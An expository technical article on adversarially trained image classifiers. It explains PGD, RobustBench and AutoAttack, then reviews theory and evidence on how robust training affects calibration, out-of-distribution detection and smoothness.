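# Calibration, out-of-distribution detection and smoothness of adversarially robust image classifiers

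## What adversarial training is and how the three properties are measured

Adversarial training is a method of training image classifiers so that small, deliberately harmful changes to an image do not change the label. In the early 2010s, researchers first described how a neural network that labels photographs with high accuracy can get many of them wrong after changes too slight for a person to notice. Adversarial training removes much of this weakness. Research on it has mostly measured success by the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack.

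People who use a classifier often rely on more than its labels. A hospital might send a scan to a radiologist whenever the classifier's confidence falls below some threshold, which helps only if the classifier makes more mistakes when its confidence is low. Agreement between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. The hospital will also eventually feed in an image that belongs to none of the classes, such as a scan of the wrong body part. Flagging such images is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Smoothness is how gradually the output changes as the image changes. Adversarial training could plausibly improve or damage any of these properties, and the published measurements conflict. Two influential studies of largely the same models even reached opposite main conclusions on calibration. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study measured, so the definitions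 need some care.

### Classifiers, confidence and attacks

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one score per class. Most of the relevant research uses three public datasets. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as deer and ships. A classifier receives each photograph as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, with three colour values per pixel. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

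The raw scores, called logits, can be any size. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. If z<sub>k</sub> is the logit of class k, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For example, the softmax function converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability, here 0.67, is its confidence. Softmax does not guarantee that predictions made with a confidence of 0.67 are correct about 67% of the time.

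An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, within some limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines this in terms of the perturbation δ, the list of changes to the pixel values. The perturbation must come from a permitted set, and adding it to the image must make the classifier give its highest score to an incorrect class. The size of the permitted set is the perturbation budget, ε.

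Most papers use one of two kinds of budget. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. The usual limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, or eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, and 4/255 on ImageNet. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

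These two budgets allow different perturbations. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, a perturbation of length 0.5 changes each value by only about 2.3/255. But the ℓ2 budget also allows an attacker to change a single value by 0.5, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Models trained against one budget therefore learn to withstand different changes from models trained against the other, and a finding about ℓ∞-robust models may not hold for ℓ2-robust ones.

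Croce and colleagues note that researchers chose these limits so that the image's true label stays the same, and that robustness to such small changes is necessary for a robust classifier but not sufficient. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four strong robust ImageNet classifiers and generated 1,008 images on which two of them disagreed, aiming for high confidence from both. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. Each classifier matched people's answers on these images about 50% of the time, which is chance. Because the researchers designed the images to produce disagreement, the result does not describe ordinary photographs, but it shows that a robust classifier can be confident in a label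 that most people would reject.

### The training objective and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training adjusts the weights of a network, the millions of numbers that determine its output, to make a loss as small as possible on average over the training images. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Adversarial training keeps the loss and puts a second optimisation inside the first:

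$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \right]$$

θ stands for the weights, f<sub>θ</sub> for the classifier, x for a training image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. For each training image, the inner maximization finds the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that perturbed image, under the original label. Each adjustment can change which perturbation is worst, so the training program has to repeat the inner search throughout training. Madry and colleagues established the standard form of this training in 2018, and most later methods are variants of it.

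No practical method computes the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it with repeated small steps. The procedure usually starts from the image plus a little random noise. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which shows for each value whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. For an ℓ∞ budget it then moves every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls any value that has strayed beyond the budget back to the edge:

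$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left( x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign} \nabla_x L\big(f_\theta(x^{(t)}),\, y\big) \right)$$

The symbol Π<sub>ε</sub> stands for that pulling back, the projection that gives the method its name. Take a pixel value that starts at 0.500, with a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255. Four steps in the same direction bring it to about 0.531, the edge of the budget, and the projection cancels any further step that way. If the gradient changes sign, the value moves back. For an ℓ2 budget the procedure steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the whole perturbation whenever its length exceeds the limit. (The method climbs the loss, although its name speaks of descent.)

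PGD finds a perturbation with a high loss, though not necessarily the highest. More steps usually help, but each requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, so training with ten steps takes roughly eleven times the computation of ordinary training. The four ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested were trained with only three steps.

The same limitation affects testing. Robust accuracy is ideally the share of test images that no permitted perturbation can turn into an error. Croce and colleagues point out that computing this exactly for such budgets is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently. An attack gives only an upper bound, because a better attack might cause errors on more images. Reznik and colleagues report that a ResNet-101, a widely used convolutional network, had a robust accuracy of 46.5% under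 PGD with 100 steps and 42.2% under AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks.

Robust models usually have lower clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images, than standard models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared published robust models with published standard models of the same architecture. Counting only exact matches, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 4.0 points with the ℓ2 budget, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100. The standard figures come from papers and model libraries with varying training recipes, so these gaps are estimates, not results of controlled experiments. They still matter for calibration because a less accurate model has to be less confident to be calibrated, so a fall in confidence after adversarial training is not by itself a fault.

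### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, among all the predictions that it makes at 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. It is overconfident where its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident where its confidence falls short. No test set contains enough predictions at exactly 80%, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the averages within each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

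$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \,\big|\, \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \,\big|$$

where n<sub>b</sub> is the number of predictions in bin b, N the total number, acc<sub>b</sub> the accuracy in the bin and conf<sub>b</sub> the mean confidence.

Suppose 100 test images fall into two bins. In the bin of 60 images, the mean confidence is 0.95 and the accuracy is 0.90, so the classifier is overconfident by 0.05. In the bin of 40 images, the mean confidence is 0.60 and the accuracy is 0.75, so it is underconfident by 0.15. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

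That figure does not show whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident overall. Over all 100 images, the mean confidence is 0.81 and the accuracy is 0.84, so the classifier is slightly underconfident on average, although most of its predictions are in the overconfident bin. The ECE also depends on the bins, and would be 0.03 if all 100 images were in one. Croce and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. A poor classifier can also have a low ECE. The CIFAR-10 test set has ten equally common classes, so a model that gave every image the same label with just over 10% confidence would have an ECE close to zero.

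Calibration also depends on both the classifier and the images it is tested on. If a model is right on 90% of clean images and 60% of the same images under attack, its average confidence must drop by 30 points under attack for it to be calibrated on both. ECE measured on clean test images doesn't show whether this happens.

A classifier can be miscalibrated because its logits are too large overall, which makes the softmax probabilities too extreme, or too small, which makes them too even. Temperature rescaling corrects this by dividing all logits by one number T before the softmax. With T = 0.5, the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example become 4, 2 and 0, and the confidence rises from 0.67 to 0.87. With T = 2, it falls to 0.51. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same. If the best T for a classifier is below 1, its original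 confidence was on the whole too low, and if it is above 1, too high.

The best temperature depends on the criterion used to choose it. Croce and colleagues searched a fine grid of temperatures for the one with the lowest ECE, whereas earlier work had minimised the cross-entropy loss, and the two criteria can give different temperatures for the same classifier. Rescaling also cannot repair every error. In the example with 100 images, the group of 60 needs lower confidence and the group of 40 needs higher, but any T other than 1 moves all confidences in the same direction. ECE before rescaling measures the error of the classifier as released, while ECE after rescaling measures the error that remains once the overall scale is corrected, so a classifier can do badly on one measure and well on the other.

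### Detecting out-of-distribution images

A CIFAR-10 classifier gives one of its ten labels to any image, even one that fits none of them, such as a photograph of a house number. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses a score to flag such images. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, and the user flags every image that falls below a chosen threshold. Croce and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10 models using images from CIFAR-100, the Street View House Numbers dataset (SVHN) and a collection of textures. CIFAR-100 is a demanding test because its small photographs of objects and animals resemble those in CIFAR-10.

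Some papers use "OOD robustness" to mean accuracy on familiar classes in an unfamiliar style, such as photographs of deer in fog. This is different from OOD detection, because a model can label foggy deer correctly and still classify an image of a house number as a ship with high confidence.

Raising the confidence threshold catches more OOD images but also flags more familiar ones by mistake, so researchers usually report a measure that covers all thresholds, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image, with a tie counted as half. Suppose that three familiar images have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD images have 0.7 and 0.5. The familiar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about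 83%. Guessing gives 50%.

A second measure, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. Lower is better. With only three familiar images, accepting at least 95% of them means accepting all three, so the threshold has to be 0.6. The detector then accepts the OOD image at 0.7 and rejects the one at 0.5, which makes the rate 50%. The same five images give an AUROC of 83%, so a detector with a respectable AUROC can still accept many OOD images at a usable threshold.

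Detection and calibration are separate properties, even though both use confidence. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every confidence in the example were halved, all six pairs would keep their order and the AUROC would still be 5/6, but the classifier's calibration would change drastically. With more than two classes, temperature rescaling can change the order of the images as well as their confidence, and so raise or lower the AUROC. This is because the same T affects an image with one other class almost as likely as the top one differently from an image with several much less likely ones.

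### Smoothness: slope and curvature

The local Lipschitz constant measures how steep a classifier is near a given image. Take all pairs of points within a small distance ε of the image x, divide the change in output between the two points by the distance between them, and keep the largest ratio:

$$L(x) = \max_{x_1,\,x_2 \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x} \frac{\| f(x_1) - f(x_2) \|}{\| x_1 - x_2 \|}$$

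A low value means that no small change to the image moves the output much. The constant is local because a global one would cover all possible inputs, most of which look like noise and never reach a classifier in practice. As with robust accuracy, researchers cannot compute the maximum exactly for a large network. They search, often with a procedure like PGD, for pairs of points between which the output changes steeply, and the steepest pair they find gives a lower bound on the true constant.

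Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. The straight line y = 100x is steep, with a Lipschitz constant of 100, but has no curvature. The parabola y = x² is almost flat within 0.1 of zero, where its slope never exceeds 0.2, but has a constant curvature of 2. For a function of thousands of pixel values, the second derivatives form a large matrix, the Hessian. A common summary of curvature is the size of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which measures curvature in the most sharply curved direction. A training method can reduce a classifier's slope without reducing its curvature, or the reverse, so evidence about one is not enough to draw conclusions about the other.

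The scale of the logits complicates comparisons of steepness. Dividing every logit by 10, as temperature rescaling with T = 10 does, makes the Lipschitz constant of the logits ten times smaller but does not change the predicted label of any image, so robust accuracy also stays the same. A model can therefore look both smooth and underconfident because its logits are small, and a comparison of two models means little unless the researcher accounts for the difference in scale or at least reports it.

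### RobustBench and the age of the surveyed models

Much of the evidence on all three properties comes from one collection of models, the RobustBench Model Zoo. RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues set up in 2020, also has public leaderboards, and anyone can download the models behind many of the entries from the Model Zoo. Researchers can therefore study dozens of robust models without training their own.

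The leaderboards only accept models that have generally non-zero gradients, give the same output each time for the same image, and don't run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. For instance, a model that rounds its input to a few coarse levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. Entrants must also supply a public paper and share the trained model with the organisers.

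Croce and colleagues evaluate the entries with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning. The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises cross-entropy. The second runs the same search with another loss, the difference of logits ratio, which depends on the margin between the correct class and its rivals and does not change when all logits are multiplied by a constant. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that withstood the earlier ones, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail. Robust accuracy varied little with the random seed, with a standard deviation below 0.02 percentage points when Croce and colleagues repeated the evaluation of four models.

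A stable estimate of robust accuracy can still be too high. One published defence reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.4%. The leaderboards therefore also list the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that any attack has achieved. The software also raises a warning when Square Attack does noticeably better than the gradient-based attacks, a common sign that the estimate is too high.

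In the 2021 version of their paper, Croce and colleagues also analysed calibration, OOD detection and smoothness, mostly on the ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 models in the Model Zoo, supplemented by the ℓ2-robust models. All models in the library at that time were variants of ResNet or WideResNet, two related convolutional designs. The adversarially trained models had robust accuracies between 41.4% and 66.6% on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget. The standard model used for comparison, a WideResNet, had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero.

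These models differ in much more than robustness. Some had extra training data. Others were also designed to train with less compute or to use a small network, and one method maximises the distance to the decision boundary instead of training at a fixed perturbation size. Any of these differences may explain a pattern across the collection, which limits what a survey of it can establish about adversarial training itself.

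Robust accuracy has improved since 2021, though less than might be expected over five years. On 2 April 2026, the leader on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget was a WideResNet from 2024, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still ranks that model first. The leader in 2021 had 92.23% and 66.56%, and the original model of Madry and colleagues had 87.14% and 44.04%. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy rose from 36.88% in 2021 to 42.66% on the RobustBench leaderboard of 3 April 2026. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget, it rose from 82.32% to 84.97%, according to the software page maintained by Croce and colleagues, as of 22 May 2026. For ImageNet, Bunzel gives a best figure of 62.12% in July 2026.

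| Dataset and budget | Models in the 2021 Model Zoo | Robust models on the leaderboard, July 2026 | Leader in 2026: clean accuracy | Leader in 2026: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 39 | 98 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 17 | 20 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14 | 38 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 5 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet figure was measured only with AutoAttack and may be somewhat too high. The model uses MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after training. On CIFAR-10, a MeanSparse model's accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse.

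Part of the progress since 2021 comes from synthetic training images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained on generated images and reached 70.69% on CIFAR-10 without outside photographs. Their best model used 50 million generated images, and the current leader used 300 million. The leaderboard now also lists vision transformers, which the Model Zoo of 2021 did not contain. Bunzel found no entry newer than 2024, so the leaderboard is no longer a complete record of the field.

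## Theory: what robust training should do to confidence, detection and slope

The models in the RobustBench library differ in architecture, training data and many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of adversarial training. In a problem with two classes and a single input value, the best standard model and the best adversarially trained model both have exact formulas that can be derived by hand, and any difference between them comes from the training objective alone.

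### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose that each "image" is one number, x. Half of the images belong to a positive class, whose values follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean +μ and variance σ². The other half belong to a negative class with mean −μ and the same variance. The two curves overlap, so even the best possible classifier makes mistakes. By Bayes' rule, the true probability that an image with value x is positive is

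$$P(+\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\mu x/\sigma^2}}$$

The classifier has one adjustable weight, w. Its logit, wx, is the positive class's score minus the negative class's score, and softmax turns this into a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−wx</sup>) for the positive class. Average cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier's probabilities equal the true ones, so standard training with unlimited data gives w = 2μ/σ².

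In adversarial training, the attacker may move x by up to ε. If w is positive, the most harmful move is to push every positive image down by the full ε and every negative image up by the same amount. The positive images then follow a Gaussian with mean μ − ε and the negative images one with mean −(μ − ε), with the variance unchanged. So adversarial training amounts to standard training on two classes that lie closer together. As long as ε is below μ, it gives

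$$w = \frac{2(\mu-\varepsilon)}{\sigma^2}$$

With μ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, adversarial training lowers the weight, which is also the slope of the logit, from 2 to 1. At x = 1 the true probability of the positive class is 88%. The standard model's confidence is also 88%, but the adversarially trained model's is 73%. The adversarially trained model is underconfident at every x except zero, where both models give 50%. Over all clean images, it is right 84.1% of the time with an average confidence of 73.5%, so its ECE is about 0.11. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the weight back to 2 and restores exact calibration. In general, the best temperature is 1 − ε/μ.

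If an attacker pushes every image 0.5 towards the other class, 73% of the images that end up at x = 1 are positive. The adversarially trained model is perfectly calibrated on these attacked images, so its underconfidence on clean images isn't a training failure. The standard model, which predicts 88%, is overconfident under attack. No single weight can be right for both sets of images, because the classifier receives only x and can't tell whether an attacker has changed it. A temperature of 0.5 improves calibration on clean images but worsens it under attack.

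Adversarial training does not change OOD detection in this example. In both models, confidence depends only on how far x is from zero, so both rank any set of images in the same order and have the same AUROC. The decision boundary also stays at zero, so robust accuracy is 69.1% for both. Adversarial training only changes the scale of the logit, so the example predicts underconfidence and a gentler slope.

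### More features and more classes

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) solves the corresponding problem for any number of input values. It derives the decision rule with the highest robust accuracy, but does not examine the rule's probabilities. For two Gaussian classes and an ℓ2 budget ε smaller than the length of the mean, this rule is the ordinary best rule with each class mean moved towards the midpoint by ε. The proof reduces the problem to one dimension and then replaces μ by μ − ε, as above. If the two classes are equally common, the boundary does not move.

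The threshold moves if one class is rarer. In one of their cases, 20% of the images are positive, the mean has length 1 and the budget is 0.5. The threshold for predicting the positive class rises from about 0.69 to 1.39, which is beyond that class's own mean, and the share of positive images correctly classified drops from 62% to 35%. Temperature rescaling also no longer repairs calibration. The true logit is now 2x − 1.39, where the constant reflects the rarity of the positive class. Adversarial training with cross-entropy halves the slope but leaves the constant unchanged, giving x − 1.39, and no single temperature T converts one into the other.

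An ℓ∞ budget has a further effect because it lets the attacker change every input value by ε at once. Dobriban and colleagues show that the best linear rule then shrinks each component of the mean by ε and sets any component smaller than ε to zero. Suppose the positive class has mean 1 in one feature and 0.3 in another, both with variance 1, and the budget is 0.5. An attack can shift the second feature's mean from 0.3 to −0.2, so the feature is useless under attack. Standard training gives the two features weights of 2 and 0.6, and adversarial training gives them 1 and 0. Here adversarial training does make the classifier more robust, by removing a feature that is informative but easy to manipulate. Robust accuracy rises from 66.3% to 69.1%, while clean accuracy falls slightly, from 85.2% to 84.1%.

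When the weights change direction, the ranking of images by confidence can change too. A typical positive image, with features 1 and 0.3, has a logit of 2.18 in the standard model and 1 in the adversarially trained one. An odd image with features 0.2 and 4 has logits of 2.8 and 0.2 respectively, so only the adversarially trained model is less confident on it than on the typical image. Another odd image, with features 1.2 and −3, has logits of 0.6 and 1.2, so only the standard model is less confident on it. Adversarial training can therefore help or harm OOD detection, depending on which features are unusual in the unfamiliar images, and the theory gives no general reason to expect either.

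Adding a third class can change the boundaries more drastically. Dobriban and colleagues consider three Gaussians in a row, with 30% of the images in the middle class and 35% in each outer class. The best standard rule assigns an interval around zero to the middle class, but a rule that never predicts the middle class can have higher robust accuracy. An image in the interval keeps its label under every attack only if it lies more than ε from both ends. An interval narrower than 2ε therefore contains no such images, and it makes the neighbouring classes easier to attack. The best robust rule either has an interval wider than 2ε or has none, and a small change in the class frequencies can make the interval disappear abruptly. The first example, in which the boundary does not change, is thus a special case. This is consistent with the lower clean accuracy of published robust models.

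The prediction of underconfidence depends less on these details. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, derive it for two classes without assuming Gaussians. Let z be the true probability of class A for some image, α the model's probability, and β the amount by which an attacker can lower the probability of the correct class. The expected loss under attack is

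$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives α = z − β(2z − 1), which rearranges to

$$\alpha-\tfrac12=(1-2\beta)\left(z-\tfrac12\right)$$

The attack pulls the model's probability towards one half, and a stronger attack pulls it further. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, for example, the model's probability is 0.82. The derivation assumes that training reaches an equilibrium and treats β as fixed, although β depends on the model's weights. Ledda and colleagues describe their theory as a guide rather than a final account. Most, but not all, of the 23 robust models they measured were underconfident on clean images.

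For deep networks with many classes, *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) gives a similar explanation. A network makes more mistakes in adversarial training than in training on clean images, and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the training favours smaller gaps between the logits. This explanation doesn't depend on Gaussian data or two classes, but it does require the network to keep making mistakes on attacked training images. A network large enough to fit nearly all of these images is penalised less for high confidence, so the degree of underconfidence should vary between models.

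### The scale of the logits

Multiplying every logit by a positive number c, as temperature rescaling does, multiplies the slope by c and changes the ECE, but does not change the predictions or the true robust accuracy. In the first Gaussian example, adversarial training multiplies the logits by 0.5. Anyone who measured only the slope would find the adversarially trained model twice as smooth, even though it is no more robust.

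Measuring the slope of the probabilities instead of the logits does not solve the problem. In the Gaussian example, the probability of the positive class, p, has slope wp(1 − p). At x = 1 this is about 0.21 for the standard model and 0.20 for the adversarially trained one, but at the boundary it is 0.5 and 0.25. Multiplying the standard model's logits by five reduces its slope at x = 1 to about 0.0005, because confidence there is 99.995% and the probability curve is almost flat. An extremely overconfident model can therefore look very smooth on most images by this measure.

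The scale of the logits can also distort measured robustness, though it does not change the true robust accuracy. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes classifiers made deliberately overconfident by dividing the logits by a temperature far below 1 at test time, which can disrupt an attack's search for a harmful perturbation. When the probability of the correct class is almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that a computer may round it to zero, and PGD then has no direction to follow. AutoAttack's scale-independent loss avoids this particular failure.

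### The margin and the guaranteed radius

A slope means little for robustness until one compares it with the margin, the amount by which the largest logit exceeds the next largest. Call the margin m. Suppose that within some region around an image, no single logit changes by more than L per unit of distance. A perturbation of size r can then lower the top logit by at most Lr and raise any other logit by at most Lr. (This uses a basic property of Lipschitz constants, which Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, state formally.) The margin shrinks by at most 2Lr, so the predicted class cannot change as long as

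$$r < \frac{m}{2L}$$

and the perturbation stays inside the region where L applies. If L instead bounds the Euclidean length of the change in the whole list of logits, the 2 becomes √2. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, credit this kind of bound to Tsuzuku and colleagues, who published it in 2018.

If a classifier gives an image logits of 2, 1 and 0, and L is 5, the margin is 1 and the guaranteed radius is 0.1. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the confidence from 67% to 99.995%, the margin to 10 and L to 50, but the radius is still 0.1. For a margin m and any positive scaling factor c, the new radius is cm/(2cL), and c cancels. Dividing the slope by the margin therefore allows models to be compared regardless of the scale of their logits.

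In the first Gaussian example, the slope and the margin both halve, so their ratio stays the same. Deep networks, however, become more robust under adversarial training. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* reports that adversarial training reduces the gaps between the logits, which by itself would make the network easier to attack, but also reduces the gradients that an attacker can exploit. The bound suggests that the gradients have to shrink more than the gaps for robustness to improve. The paper also found that part, but not all, of the reduction in the gaps came from an overall reduction in the size of the logits. Deep networks therefore show both a change of scale, as in the Gaussian example, and a change in the function that no temperature could reproduce.

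The bound guarantees a stable prediction when L is small compared with the margin, but a large L does not imply that an attack exists. Adding the same steep function of the image to every logit can make the Lipschitz constant of the logits arbitrarily large without changing the differences between them, so every probability and prediction stays the same.

Computing L exactly is NP-hard, as Delattre and colleagues note. Searching for steep pairs of points gives only a lower bound on L, and the radius computed from it guarantees nothing because it may be too large. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a valid upper bound, but usually one far above the true value. Avant and Morgansen derived much tighter local bounds for networks as large as VGG-16, an older image classifier. Another solution is to build a network whose constant cannot exceed 1. *Intriguing Properties of Robust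 Classification* (2024) uses such networks because the margin alone gives a guaranteed radius for each image. The share of test images whose guaranteed radius is large enough is a conservative estimate of robust accuracy.

### Well-separated classes

In the Gaussian examples the classes overlap, so some mistakes are inevitable. Photographs of deer and ships may not overlap. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how close images from different classes come to each other in four datasets. It used the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest difference in any single pixel value.

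| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

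Every distance is more than twice the budget, so no perturbation within the budget can move an image in these comparisons halfway to an image of another class. Yang and colleagues first had to exclude a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. In SVHN, they excluded three of 73,257 training images.

They then proved that separation of this kind is enough for a classifier to be accurate, robust and smooth at once. Suppose that any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, define the function

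$$f_i(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest image of class } i}{r}$$

and let the classifier choose the class with the smallest value. Moving x by some distance changes its distance to any fixed set of images by at most the same amount, so each f<sub>i</sub> has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. At an image of class y, the value f<sub>y</sub> is 0 and every other value is at least 2. The margin is thus at least 2, and the bound from the previous section gives a radius of 2/(2/r), which is r. The classifier labels every image correctly and keeps doing so under any perturbation smaller than r. For the training images of CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

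Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in image classification. Tsipras and colleagues had constructed a distribution on which any highly accurate classifier must have low robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in that distribution overlap and that the perturbation budget is at least as large as the distance between the class means, whereas the usual budgets for images are much smaller than the distances in the table. Dobriban and colleagues also prove a trade-off that no amount of data or computation can remove, for Gaussian classes that overlap and are not equally common. These results are compatible because they assume different things about the data.

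If the separation assumption holds and a classifier is right on every image, even under attack, then full confidence is correct on both clean and attacked images, and adversarial training need not lower it. Underconfidence would then come from failing to find the ideal classifier, or from the scale of its output. For example, with ten classes, applying softmax to −f<sub>i</sub> turns the scores of the distance-based classifier above into probabilities. For an image at distance exactly 2r from all nine other classes, the classifier's confidence is only 45%, although it is never wrong. Multiplying the scores by ten would raise the confidence to almost 100% without changing any predictions.

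The theorem proves that such a classifier exists but gives no practical way of finding it. The classifier depends on the distance to every image that could belong to a class, including those nobody has photographed. With only the training images, the rule becomes nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image and isn't guaranteed to be right on new ones. Separation in a finite dataset also doesn't prove that the classes themselves are separated, because a larger sample might contain closer pairs. Yang and colleagues argue that such pairs must at least be rare, since the few exceptions were the only ones in the test sets.

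The theorem also does not imply that adversarial training will make a network behave like this classifier on new images. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the methods that gave the smoothest networks also had large gaps between training and test accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* likewise places the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. For Gaussian classes, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) showed in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* that, at a fixed degree of separation relative to noise and attack, the best achievable excess error is proportional to the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. The improvement that Wang and colleagues obtained from millions of synthetic images also suggests that the amount of data matters. The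 best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is still far below what separation would permit.

### Confidence far from the training data

All of these arguments concern images in or near the training distribution. Farther away, confidence can be unjustifiably high however the model was trained. In the first Gaussian example, the standard and adversarially trained models both assign confidence above 99.99% to an input of x = 10, which is far outside both classes. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a large family of neural networks has the same defect.

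A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and linear operations such as convolutions computes a piecewise linear function. The network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant.

Now take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The input moves outwards along a straight line. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line that has left it can't come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of each class k has the form

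$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, s_k + a_k$$

where s<sub>k</sub> is a fixed rate of growth and a<sub>k</sub> a constant. Unless two classes tie for the largest rate, one logit pulls away from all the others, and its softmax probability approaches 1. With ten classes, equal constants and a lead of 0.1 per unit of α over every other class, the confidence at α = 100 is already 99.96%.

The proof assumes that no two classes have identical linear parts in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so it also covers adversarially trained ReLU networks. Adversarial training only controls the output within a small distance of the training images. It may reduce the rates of growth far away, but the lead still grows without limit, and the confidence reaches 99.9% at a larger α. Raising the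 temperature T also only increases the α required, since doubling T halves the lead but doesn't stop it from growing. Rejecting inputs with low confidence doesn't exclude inputs far from the training images, because their confidence is high.

Radial basis function networks don't have this defect. Each logit in such a network is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions centred on the training images. Hein and colleagues prove that all logits approach zero far from the data, so the probabilities become nearly equal. The theorem for piecewise linear networks also doesn't cover vision transformers, which are not piecewise linear.

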